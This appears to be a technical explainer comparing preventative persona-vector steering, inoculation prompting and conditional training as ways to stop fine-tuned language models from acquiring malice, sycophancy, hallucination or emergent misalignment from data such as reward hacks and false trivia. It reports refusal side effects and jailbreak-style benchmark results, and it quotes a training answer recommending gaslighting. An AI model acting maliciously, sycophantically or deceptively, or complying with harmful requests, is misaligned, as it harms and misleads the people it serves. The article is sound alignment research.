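The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they still steered the finished chat model towards the trait. An early vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the one from the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Steering therefore seems to work even with a fairly rough vector. Some traits may not have a good vector, though, since a usable one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the models during answer generation, not during training.

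Because the recipe starts from prompts, it shares some of inoculation prompting's trouble with traits that a model can't or won't show. Riché and colleagues tried it on three such traits, including hate speech, and no pair of answers passed the filter. They then dropped the coherence requirement and kept the 100 pairs with the largest difference in trait score. With these weaker vectors, preventative steering still performed well for two of the three traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports another workaround, transferring the vector from a related fine-tuned model to the one that resists the standard recipe.

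### Adding the vector

During fine-tuning, the training program replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

at every token, where α is the strength of the push (written ε earlier). The vector itself stays fixed while the weights, or more often a LoRA adapter, learn from the data.

Most experiments add the vector at a single layer somewhat past the middle of the network. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, researchers usually choose layer 20 because steering was effective there in earlier tests. For other models, Grant and colleagues used the layer at the same relative depth. Some researchers add a vector at every layer instead, so a strength of 2 may be a much larger push in one experiment than in another.

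Vectors also differ in length. To make strengths comparable, Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescale the vector:

h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the average length of the activations at that layer. With c = 0.1, the added vector is one-tenth of that average length, whatever the model. The training experiments described below use the simpler formula.

Stronger steering prevents more of the unwanted trait, but it can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 5 with a malice vector and chose 5, because weaker steering prevented less emergent misalignment and sometimes made the answers much less coherent. Grant and colleagues measured the side effect on wanted learning by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers written entirely in capitals. Without a defence, the model scored 91.9 out of 100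 for malice and wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. At strength 2, malice fell to 37.5 and capitals to 50.8%. Strengths of 3 and above removed nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. At strength 100, on similar data, the model produced only strings of unrelated words.

Inoculation prompts had about the same drawback in this experiment. Rotating three prompts reduced malice to 31.5 and capitals to 54.8%. A single fixed prompt prevented malice almost entirely but also blocked the capitals.

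### Why the vector points towards the trait

Steering a model towards malice during training can limit how malicious it becomes, because the weights then have to supply less of the trait themselves. In a simplified example, suppose the trait is a single number, the amount of activation along v, and the original model is at 0 while the training answers require 10. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply 10. If the vector supplies 8 during training, the weights need to supply only 2, and the model is at 2 once the vector is removed. If the vector instead subtracted 8 during training, the weights would have to supply 18 to produce the same answers, and the finished model would be more malicious than one trained without any defence.

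The example also suggests that too strong a push would leave the finished model with less of the trait than it had originally, since a vector that supplies 15 leaves the weights to learn −5. Grant and colleagues found something like this in models that were already malicious. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on intensely malicious answers and then continued training on the same data. With steering at strength 2, the model ended up 61 points less malicious than with plain training, whereas their rotating inoculation prompts made a difference of less than one point. On a model with milder malice, single fixed prompts lowered the score by 4.8 points relative to plain training, and steering lowered it by 28.2. Their gradient measurements also show training pushing back against the vector.

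The direction of the push matters. With a random vector of the same length in place of the malice vector, the model still acquired 98% of the malice it learned without a defence. But the example reduces what a network learns to a single number, and steering sometimes fails where the example implies it should work. For hallucination (stating invented things as fact), steering at strength 2 lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 99.3 to 86.0. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, steering made almost no difference even at strength 3, while inoculation prompts lowered the score to 56.3. Prompts also worked far better against malice in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 0.9 with them and 55.8 with steering.

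These results all come from supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers while the vector is applied, and Kaczér and colleagues found that a malice vector prevented a small model from improving at mathematics.

### Subtracting the vector at inference

A developer can also fine-tune a model normally and then replace h with h − αv whenever the model writes a response. This method, called inference-time steering, leaves the trait in the weights, so the developer has to keep applying it for as long as the model is in use. It also affects every response, including those in which the trait would not have appeared.

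Two of the inventors of preventative steering compared the two approaches on a common task, teaching a model new facts. They expected this to encourage hallucination. A true fact the model has never encountered resembles a statement it has made up, in that the original model would have been unlikely to produce either. Training on new facts may therefore also teach the model a general readiness to assert things it doesn't know.

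They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, later than the training data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They turned each fact into 20 differently worded questions and answers, fine-tuned the Qwen model on all of them, and tested it with new wordings of the questions. A judge model also scored 200 answers to other questions for hallucination. The original model scored about 20 out of 100, and the researchers looked for the strength at which each kind of steering returned the fine-tuned model to that score. They steered all layers in both cases.

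| Model | Strength needed | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 6% |
| After plain fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| With the vector subtracted at inference | 2.0 | 37% |
| With preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

The original model's 6% came from facts it could plausibly infer from earlier events. Plain fine-tuning added 87 percentage points. Preventative steering kept 73 of those points, and inference-time steering kept 31. Inference-time steering also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, while preventative steering left it intact.

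The comparison is fair because the two methods are matched on hallucination, and the gap is large. However, the result comes from a single dataset and one fairly small model. The model trained with preventative steering also missed about one in six of the facts that plain fine-tuning taught, which a customer who wanted the model to know those facts would notice.

### Training on harmless data

A host might want to steer every fine-tuning job as a precaution, including jobs with harmless data. The same two researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two harmless medical datasets. One contained normal, correct answers, and the other contained answers the model had written itself, so training on it should hardly change the model's behaviour. They steered the model with vectors for malice, sycophancy and hallucination, again at all layers and a range of strengths.

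Without steering, the model learned none of these traits from either dataset. The original model showed some sycophancy and hallucination, and both fell to about zero with steering, while malice stayed at zero. MMLU scores barely changed.

These results are encouraging, but they also show that the method changes the model even when the training data is clean. In the single-number example, harmless answers require no shift along v, so the weights learn to offset any push from the vector by moving in the opposite direction. Few customers would complain about less sycophancy or fewer invented facts. But a vector for a more ambiguous trait, such as bluntness or humour, might well remove something a customer wanted, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would not detect the loss.

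### Vectors against prompts

A team in the SPAR research fellowship, whose supervisors included several developers of inoculation prompting, compared the two methods in four supervised settings. They ran each with three random seeds:

- **Sycophancy.** They adapted Wichers and colleagues' greatest-common-divisor experiment, using the same model, Gemma 2B Instruct.
- **Obvious lies.** They trained Qwen3-32B on 6,000 trivia questions with deliberately false answers, which can cause emergent misalignment.
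- **Reward hacks.** They trained Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct on about 1,000 examples of low-stakes hacking, which can also cause emergent misalignment.
- **Languages.** They trained the same Mistral model on mathematics answers in an equal mix of Spanish and French, and in another version in Spanish, French and German.

In the sycophancy setting, preventative steering with a vector made from prompts close to the training task suppressed the trait almost completely, and more effectively than the inoculation prompts, without making the model worse at the problems. A vector made from prompts further from the task was less effective than the inoculation prompts, so preventative steering still requires choosing prompts well.

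Steering also did better in the language settings. A model trained on Spanish and French while steered with a Spanish vector used less Spanish afterward than one trained with the best of six inoculation set-ups. The team made the language vectors from 50 held-out examples of each language. A developer could make a vector the same way for any trait that has labelled examples, even one they can't describe in a prompt.

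#### Negative and combined vectors

One advantage of vectors over prompts is that a developer can reverse, scale and add them. If pushing towards a trait during training keeps it out of the weights, pushing away from it should train more of it into the weights, as in the example where the weights had to supply 18. This could help when a dataset shows a desired trait only weakly.

In the three-language setting, subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the finished model answer in Spanish much more often. Training with a prompt that forbade Spanish made the model use less Spanish, although it should have had the same effect as subtracting the vector, since the model would have had to learn Spanish against the instruction. As with Tan and colleagues' prompts about hating owls, naming a trait can apparently inoculate against it even when the instruction is to avoid it.

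Subtracting a persona vector was less reliable outside the toy settings. Subtracting the sycophancy vector increased sycophancy where the opposite prompt did not, and the team reports a similar advantage for the reward hacks. In training on the obvious lies, neither subtracting the malice vector nor telling the model in a prompt that it was not malicious increased misalignment.

Combining vectors worked well for languages. Adding the Spanish and French vectors together during training produced a model that answered almost entirely in German. With only the Spanish vector added, the model used more French than German, and also subtracting one-tenth of the German vector made the two nearly equal. Prompts that named two languages had much weaker effects in the right direction, and they failed when one of the two instructions was negative. Languages are unusually distinct, though, and vectors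 for overlapping traits such as malice and sycophancy may not combine as well.

#### Putting the prompt or vector back

The SPAR team also tested whether the suppressed trait returned when they restored the training conditions. When they gave the finished models the inoculation prompt, the steered models showed less sycophancy, less misalignment after training on the obvious lies, and less of the unwanted language than the inoculated models. After training on reward hacks, both kinds of model were about equally misaligned under the prompt.

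This comparison somewhat favours steering, because the inoculated model had seen that exact prompt throughout training and the steered model never had. The closest equivalent for a steered model is to add the vector back, which the team did in the two settings with emergent misalignment. This caused little misalignment, but in the obvious-lies setting the vector was also ineffective on the original model and on one trained without a defence. The test therefore can't show whether steered models had learned the trait but showed it only when the vector was present. The team also tested models with the system prompts used to extract the malice vector. Under these prompts, steered models were on average less misaligned than inoculated ones.

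#### How much misalignment there was to prevent

A reader commenting on the comparison pointed out a weakness in its results on emergent misalignment. Both methods eliminated the misalignment, but even without a defence, only 1.4% of answers were misaligned after training on reward hacks and 2.6% after training on obvious lies. The answers also came from just eight questions. Sampling each question more often gives a more precise rate for those questions but no more information about others. The reader added that in the original study of emergent misalignment, the rate was about two-thirds lower on questions written in advance than on these eight.

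The objection is strong. With rates this low, one or two unusual questions could account for the whole effect, and a drop to zero can't show that one method is better than the other. The negative-vector result for reward hacks has the same problem. The findings on sycophancy and languages don't depend on those eight questions, so they are the main evidence for steering over prompts. The reader also noted that fine-tuning may change how readily a model follows instructions or refuses harmful requests, which could distort the tests that restored a prompt.

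### Side effects on refusal

Standard capability tests may miss changes in a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination, and steered each with the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They steered at a single layer, which for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination.

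They measured refusal with three benchmarks. HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model fulfils harmful requests. They used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, which also contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives the HarmBench results, along with how much of the trait remained at the highest steering strength. Without steering, every model showed its trained trait in 89% to 100% of cases.

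| Model | Trait | HarmBench attack success, strength 0 | HarmBench attack success, strength 3 | Trait remaining at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
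| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success happened at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated in more than 96% of cases. A developer who measured only hallucination would have concluded that the vector did almost nothing. Capability tests would not have revealed the change either, since coherence stayed level or rose slightly and MMLU moved by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs.

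In this case the side effect was mostly beneficial. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering was largely undoing damage from the fine-tuning. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data fulfilled far more harmful requests than models trained on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data seem to weaken refusal a great deal.

How far steering restored refusal varied by benchmark. With the hallucination vector, HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores approached zero on both Qwen models, but on XSTest the 7B model still complied with roughly 25% to 30% of the unsafe prompts, and the 14B model with 37% to 43%.

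With the sycophancy vector, even the direction of the change differed between benchmarks. Llama became more compliant on HarmBench but slightly less compliant on XSTest, from 8.5% to about 6.5%. For the 14B Qwen model, the HarmBench rate was the same at the lowest and highest steering strengths and the StrongREJECT rate fell from 67% to 61%, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Testing that model only on HarmBench would have missed a substantial increase in unsafe answers.

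Each figure comes from a single training run, and the audit gives no confidence intervals. The hallucination results are probably not just noise, because attack success fell by at least 39 points on all three models. Changes of a few points with the sycophancy vector could easily be chance. The exact relation between strength and refusal is also uncertain. On Llama, for instance, attack success with the hallucination vector fell to a minimum of 14.5% at strength 2.25 and then rose. For the 14B model, the researchers scaled up the layer choices from the 7B model without testing alternatives, so a better layer might have suppressed more of the trait or affected refusal differently.

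## How a prompt and a steering vector change the training signal

Researchers often say that inoculation prompts and preventative steering both work by accounting for the undesired trait, which leaves less of it for the weights to learn. Tan and colleagues proposed this explanation for prompts, which make the trait less surprising and so lower the loss on it.

They found some support for this in the Spanish and capitals data. During training, they tracked the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under a neutral system prompt, gave to ten fixed responses that showed only one of the two habits. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, capitalised English responses soon became very likely, while the probability of lower-case Spanish ones levelled off early. This shows that the model learned to capitalise but did not learn to respond in Spanish, though it doesn't explain why.

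*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) puts the idea into a formula. Let p₀ be the original model and c the inoculation prompt. The amount that the prompt explains of a response y is

A = log p₀(y | c, x) − log p₀(y | x)

Suppose the original model gives a malicious answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the prompt raises this to 1 in 10, and training on the data would raise it to 1 in 2. Without the prompt, training has to increase the log probability by about 6.2. With the prompt, which provides 4.6 of that increase, changes to the weights only have to provide the remaining 1.6.

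If this is how both methods work, the loss on malicious training answers should fall when the prompt or vector is present. Grant and colleagues found that prompts do lower this loss, but that a vector can raise it and still protect the model.

### A one-number illustration

Adding a loss to the earlier single-number example shows how that is possible. As an illustration only, let h be the activation along the persona vector, d the value that the data call for and ε the amount that the vector adds, and suppose that training can adjust h directly. The loss is

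L = (h + ε − d)² / 2

Its gradient with respect to h is h + ε − d. Training moves h in the opposite direction, so the push on h is

d − h − ε

If ε is smaller than d − h, the vector supplies only part of what is missing and training still raises h. Once ε exceeds d − h, the push changes sign and training lowers h. Either way, training ends when the push reaches zero, at h = d − ε. For a model that starts at h = 0 with data that call for d = 10, this gives:

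| ε | Loss at the start | Push on h at the start | Value of h after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | +10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| 15 | 12.5 | −5 | −5 |
| 25 | 112.5 | −15 | −15 |

With ε = 8, "less left to learn" is a fair description. With ε = 25, the starting loss is more than twice what it was without the vector, yet the trained model ends up furthest from the trait. The final value of h doesn't depend on its starting value. A model that already has the trait (h = 10) would learn nothing from the same data without the vector, but training with ε = 8 would lower h to 2.

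### How the experiment compares the two methods

In their main experiments, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers that the model had written under suitable prompts. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating that person. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for three epochs (passes through the data), then had a judge model score 200 new answers for malice from 0 to 100. The error bars show variation between answers, not between training runs.

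Either method can look better if it is used at a higher strength, so the researchers matched the two on the capitals test described earlier. They used three prompts, the smallest number that preserved at least half of the capitalisation, and a steering strength of 2, which came closest to matching their result. On the ordinary malicious data, these settings reduced the malice score from about 92 to 32 with prompts and 33 with the vector. Malice levelled off early under steering but rose gradually with prompts.

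Most irrelevant prompts and vectors barely helped here, which counts against the rival explanation that the model just learns to be malicious whenever something unusual is present. The placebo prompt that Tan and colleagues tried had already counted against it. Like the random vector described earlier, a sycophancy vector of the same length did little, leaving 95% of the malice that the model would have learned without a defence. Prompts stating facts such as the speed of light left 97%, and instructions to be neutral left 95%.

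Sycophancy prompts were an exception, leaving 66% of the malice on average, although one brought the score down to 12.1 and another left it at 84.0. Association also plays some part in both methods. Changing the system prompt at test time removed most of the remaining malice, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* links the return of suppressed traits to how closely the model's internal state resembles the training context.

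### The gradient along the persona vector

To see what training was trying to change, Grant and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at layer 20, where they also added the vector. They then measured how well the opposite of this gradient aligned with the malice vector v:

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

The cosine is averaged over the tokens that follow the prompt. A positive value means training pushes the activations towards malice, and a negative value means it pushes them away. The table shows C and the average loss per token on 200 training examples for the model before any fine-tuning.

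| Present during the measurement | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 | 3.703 |
| Malice vector, strength 2 | −0.0214 | 3.968 |
| Malice prompts | 0.0023 | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.831 |

The cosines are small because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and only a little of the gradient lies along any one direction. Still, the steering vector reverses the push towards malice, while the prompts reduce it to nearly zero.

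A random vector also makes training push back along its own direction, as the illustration would suggest. But the data weren't pushing the model in that direction, so the push towards malice remained.

This measurement is indirect because training changes weights, not activations. The change in one token's activation also depends on the gradients at other tokens, because all tokens share the same weights. To check that the gradient was informative, the researchers made a single update to the original model with each defence, then removed the defence and measured the activations. At layer 20, the vector turned the update away from malice, relative to an undefended update, in all 100 examples, and the prompts did so in 93. The actual fine-tuning used a different optimiser and trained only an adapter, so this check supports the measure but does not show that it tracks every training step.

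The reversal is strongest at the start of training. Over the steered run, C rose from −0.0226 to −0.0040, close to the resting point that the illustration predicts. When the researchers measured the same model without the vector, C rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308 during training. This also fits the illustration, because a model that has adapted to the vector falls further short of the behaviour in the data when the vector is missing. It may mean that later training on similar data without the vector would push the model towards malice again.

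Compared with the original model, average activation along the malice vector v was 7.0 units lower after training with steering, 2.2 units higher after training with prompts, and 5.7 units higher after training with no defence. Yet the steered model scored about 33 for malice, while the original scored 0. A model can therefore be more malicious than another despite having less activation along v, so this activation alone can't measure malice.

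### Why the loss can rise

At strength 2, the malice vector raised the loss to 3.968, about the same as the 3.938 from a random vector of the same length. The malice vector lowered the loss at low strengths, with the minimum at 0.75, but above 1 the loss was higher than with no vector. Protection kept improving above strength 1, as the malice score after training fell from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

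The gradient and the loss are closely related. Since steering adds εv at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ ∇ₕL · v

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The left side is how fast the loss changes as the vector gets stronger. The right side is the gradient along v, whose sign C approximates. The loss therefore reaches its minimum at the strength where the total push changes from towards the trait to away from it. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more than the data call for, so the loss rises and training pushes back.

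Grant and colleagues checked how well C followed this rule, since C weights tokens differently from the exact sum. For the malice vector, C changed sign between strengths 0.5 and 0.75, and the loss was lowest at 0.75. The sign change was within 0.41 of the loss minimum in all 44 combinations of vectors, data and prompts. Adding the malice prompts to the malice vector moved the minimum from 0.75 to 0.25, as if the prompts had already supplied part of the push.

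With steering, the loss measures the size of the model's errors, and the gradient along v gives the direction of those same errors. "Explaining away" describes the effect of a weak vector reasonably well, but the effect of a vector strong enough to protect the model is closer to overcorrection.

### Forcing the gradient

The measurements so far show that steering reverses the gradient, but not that the reversal protects the model. To test whether it does, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient directly during one epoch of training. At every layer and token, they either forced the gradient's component along the malice vector away from malice, forced it towards malice, or deleted it, and left the rest of the gradient unchanged. The table gives the malice scores after training.

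| Defence | Gradient unaltered | Forced away from malice | Forced towards malice | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Vector | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

The effect depends on the direction. Forcing the component away from malice almost completely protected an undefended model, and forcing it towards malice overrode both defences. Forcing it towards malice produced a score of 97.7 even when the training answers were harmless. The same intervention along a random direction left the undefended model's score at about 90.

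Deleting the component along v did not protect the undefended model, which became as malicious as before, presumably because it could learn the trait through other directions. The deletion also left the prompts' protection intact. Prompts therefore seem to work almost entirely by means other than bringing the push along v close to zero. Under steering, the deletion raised malice from 23.6 to 43.2, still less than half the undefended score, so steering's reversal of the push accounts for part of its effect.

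Another analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared the gradients with and without each defence and found the main direction of the difference. For the vector, this single direction accounted for 65% of the squared size of the change, compared with 39% for the prompts. But even the main direction of the vector's change was only loosely aligned with v, with a cosine of 0.254. They calculated that no more than about 8% of the total change could lie along v.

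Forcing the gradient isn't a practical defence. Forcing it towards malice cut the undefended model's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0. Forcing it away from malice for three epochs pushed the activations so far along the vector that the model produced nonsense. Ordinary steering avoids this at moderate strengths because its push weakens as the model adapts, while the forced version pushes in the same direction at every step. The prompts' protection fades over three epochs, with the score rising from 1.2 after this shorter run to about 32. The experiment can't show whether deleting the component would still matter after three epochs.

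### Removing a trait the model already has

If the illustration is right, steering should work on a model that has already learned the trait, and the result should depend on the vector's strength, not the model's starting point. As described earlier, steering removed most of the malice from an intensely malicious model, while rotating prompts removed almost none.

Grant and colleagues found that steering reduced malice more at higher strengths, from 8.9 points below undefended training at strength 0.5 to 88.4 points below at strength 9. At each strength, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the amount of malice the same vector prevented in a fresh model, roughly as expected from the illustration. Steering also reduced an existing habit of talking like a pirate from 87.9 to 12.9, and one of writing in capitals from 97.8 to 25.1. Rotating prompts reduced them only to 80.2 and 96.6. Hallucination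 was the only trait that steering did not reduce.

Prompts had a small effect partly because several were used in rotation, while most earlier studies used one fixed prompt. On the model with milder malice, fixed prompts contributed the 4.8 points mentioned earlier, but the three rotating prompts contributed almost nothing. In two models that had learned the trait in shorter runs, fixed prompts contributed 8.7 and 10.4 points, while steering contributed about 31 in both. So prompts can remove some of an existing trait, but much less than steering can. On the intensely malicious model, a single fixed prompt removed at most 1.6 points.

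Grant and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only account for loss that is still there. Once a model has learned the trait, it already predicts the data well, so there is little loss left for the prompt to account for. Consistent with this, C on the milder data was 0.0141 for the original model but −0.0039 for the model that had already learned the trait. A vector doesn't need any remaining loss, because adding it creates a new error that training then has to correct.

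The formula that Wichers and colleagues use for choosing prompts suggests a related but conjectural explanation for why fixed prompts worked only on the milder trait. It implies that a prompt will reduce a trait below its original level if the prompt makes the model show more of the trait than the training data do. The researchers saw one such case in their experiments on writing style. An instruction to be cruel could plausibly make the model more malicious than the mildly malicious data, but is unlikely to make it more malicious than the intensely malicious answers.

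### Predicting whether a vector will work

Computing C takes one forward and one backward pass over a few hundred examples, so a developer could use it to test a vector before training. Grant and colleagues tried this with vectors made for a different trait. At strength 5, the malice vector turned the gradient strongly away from both malice and sycophancy. The sycophancy vector turned it away from sycophancy, but the push towards malice remained at layer 20. Going by these results, the malice vector should protect against both traits and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

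The training results were consistent with this. On sycophantic data, the malice vector reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. On malicious data, the sycophancy vector reduced the malice score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors have similar lengths, so strength alone doesn't explain the difference.

The measure is less reliable for other traits and models. The table shows C before training and the trait score afterwards. The number after each model's name is the steering strength.

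| Trait and model | C, no defence | C, vector | C, prompts | Score, no defence | Score, vector | Score, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, Qwen2.5-7B (2) | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B (2) | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | −0.0070 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B (9) | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 0.0057 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B (2) | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | −0.0018 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
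| Malice, Llama-3.1-8B (6) | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | −0.0063 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

For hallucination, the vector strongly reversed the gradient but protected poorly. The Spanish vector protected completely even though C stayed slightly positive. The chosen strength fell in a narrow range where the vector's effect on C vanished, and C was clearly negative at strengths of 1.5 and 3. For sycophancy, the gradient did not push towards the trait in the first place, yet both defences worked. On Llama, the vector changed C about seven times as much as the prompt did, but the prompt protected much better.

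The measure did correctly predict two results on the smaller Qwen3-4B, with slightly different averaging over tokens. For pirate speech, the vector reversed the gradient, and training with it lowered the score from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination, the gradient already pointed away from the trait without a defence, and the vector had almost no effect. A developer could reasonably use C to reject a vector that, after a few strengths have been tried, still leaves a strong push towards the trait. A favourable value is weaker evidence that a vector will work, and C doesn't help in choosing between a vector and a prompt.

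### What remains unexplained about prompts

Prompts lower the loss on malicious answers, so explaining away fits them better than it fits vectors. But it doesn't explain why rotating through more prompts weakens the protection. The model scored 1.7 for malice with one fixed prompt, 31.6 with three in rotation and 75.7 with ten. If each prompt makes the answers unsurprising, rotating them should work about as well as repeating one.

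The gradient doesn't explain this either. For sycophancy, nine fixed prompts gave an average score of 5.6, while rotating sets of three, four and five prompts gave 41.1, 52.6 and 79.5. But the values of C for the rotating sets were within the range of the fixed prompts, so the difference must build up over many training steps. Grant and colleagues suspect that the prompt's consistency matters, which would make sense if the model partly learns to connect the trait with one recurring piece of text.

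Another possibility is that a prompt acts like a steering vector that varies from layer to layer. To test this, the researchers measured how the malice prompts changed the average activations at each layer, then trained models with those changes added as vectors and without the prompts. These models scored 13.0 for malice, so the vectors protected better than the three rotating prompts they came from. But the gradients with the vectors were less similar to the gradients under the prompts (average cosine 0.428) than the gradients with no defence were (0.665). Adding the full change at every layer may have exaggerated it, because each layer's change already carries over to the next. The test therefore rules out this construction, not every explanation based on activations.

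Prompts can also suppress traits that they don't mention. As noted earlier, a single prompt about malice also blocked capitalisation. Grant and colleagues found that, on the same data, a single prompt about capitals reduced malice to 18% of its undefended level. Neutral prompts had neither effect. If a prompt only explained the behaviour it describes, the model should still have learned the other trait. With the training recipe that Tan and colleagues used, the prompt about capitals left 79% of the malice and the prompt about malice left 39% of the capitalisation, so much of the effect depends on details such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and where the prompt goes.

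The source of the training answers matters too. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, a prompt about Spanish preserved 98% of the capitalisation under Tan and colleagues' recipe when the Spanish answers were translations, but only 58% when the model had written them in Spanish itself. In the original version of the reverse experiment, which inoculated against capitals, nearly all the answers stayed in Spanish. When Grant and colleagues repeated it with the same model and recipe, the prompt about capitals also reduced the Spanish score from 99.3 to 21.5, and they could not find the reason.

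## Conditional training on tagged data

In conditional training, developers tag each example as good or bad, train the model on all of them, and then put the good tag in every prompt once the model is in use. The model can still learn vocabulary and facts from the bad examples, and the tag indicates which kind of text to produce.

Researchers have steered text generators with tags since at least 2017. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues built CTRL, a language model trained on documents that each began with a tag, called a control code, for some property such as the document's source. A user could then type the same code to get text of that kind. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) turned this into a safety method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by basing the tags on a score for undesirable content.

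### How the tags work

Korbak and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. They tried to prevent three things in separate experiments: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the standard style guide. The procedure was the same each time:

1. Split each document into segments x¹, …, xⁿ, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in code.
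2. Have an automatic scorer give each segment a score R(xⁱ), where higher is better. For toxicity, this is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, according to a classifier.
3. Put a control token cⁱ before each segment, which is "good" if R(xⁱ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise.
4. Train on everything, tags included, with the loss L = −log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ).
5. To generate text, start with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

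The last step has to block the bad token because the model has learned to write tags as well as text. Otherwise it could produce a bad tag halfway through an answer and continue with the kind of text that tag marks. The researchers also left a random 1% of segments untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no loss of safety.

The threshold t determines which segments get the good tag. If it is too lenient, some toxic sentences get the good tag and the model learns to imitate them, while a threshold that is too strict puts the bad tag on harmless sentences and leaves the model fewer examples of the text it should produce. For personal information and code style, the researchers set t to zero, so a single detected violation made a segment bad. The toxicity classifier gives every sentence some probability of being toxic, so they needed a cut-off above zero and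 chose about 0.06%. They compared settings by how much undesirable text the trained model produced and how closely its predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much more capable model.

### Results against filtering

The main alternative was filtering, which deletes documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest to keep the amount of training the same. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering was often nearly as good and did better on code style, but for code and personal information it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. Of the five methods, only conditional training offered one of the best trade-offs on all three tasks.

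On HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, filtering matched or beat conditional training. In another test, a separate language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would bring out the unwanted text. The tagged models resisted much better than ordinary ones, but their scores were still getting worse in the last round.

Tagging worked less well when it started late in training, which is the most relevant result for fine-tuning. When Korbak and colleagues tagged the data throughout training, the score for personal information was 0.0013 (lower is better). It was 0.0018 when they tagged only the second half and 0.0023 when they tagged only the last tenth. Adding the new tag tokens to an already trained model also made the model worse for the first 100 million tokens of training. A fine-tuning file of 5,000 examples with 300 tokens each has only 1.5 million tokens, so a tag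 in ordinary words, which the model already understands, is probably better.

A model trained only on tagged text may also need a tag to perform well. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tagged documents with the address of the website they came from. Without an address, the model's accuracy on one set of science questions was 28.8%, compared with 42.7% after ordinary training. Leaving out the addresses for the last 10% of training fixed this. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) marks only unsafe text, so the model doesn't need a tag for good text. During generation, the program avoids continuations in which the model is likely to write the marker, so the host has to control how the model generates text.

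### Ten examples, two methods

Conditional training and inoculation prompting both tie the bad behaviour to a context that users shouldn't encounter, but only conditional training needs a label for every example.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on ten old replies from its support desk. All ten contain correct information about the product, but three insult the customer. For conditional training, someone adds "Quality: good" to the prompts of the seven polite replies and "Quality: bad" to the prompts of the other three. After deployment, the company adds "Quality: good" to every request. If the model reproduces the behavior it saw with that tag, it will not insult customers.

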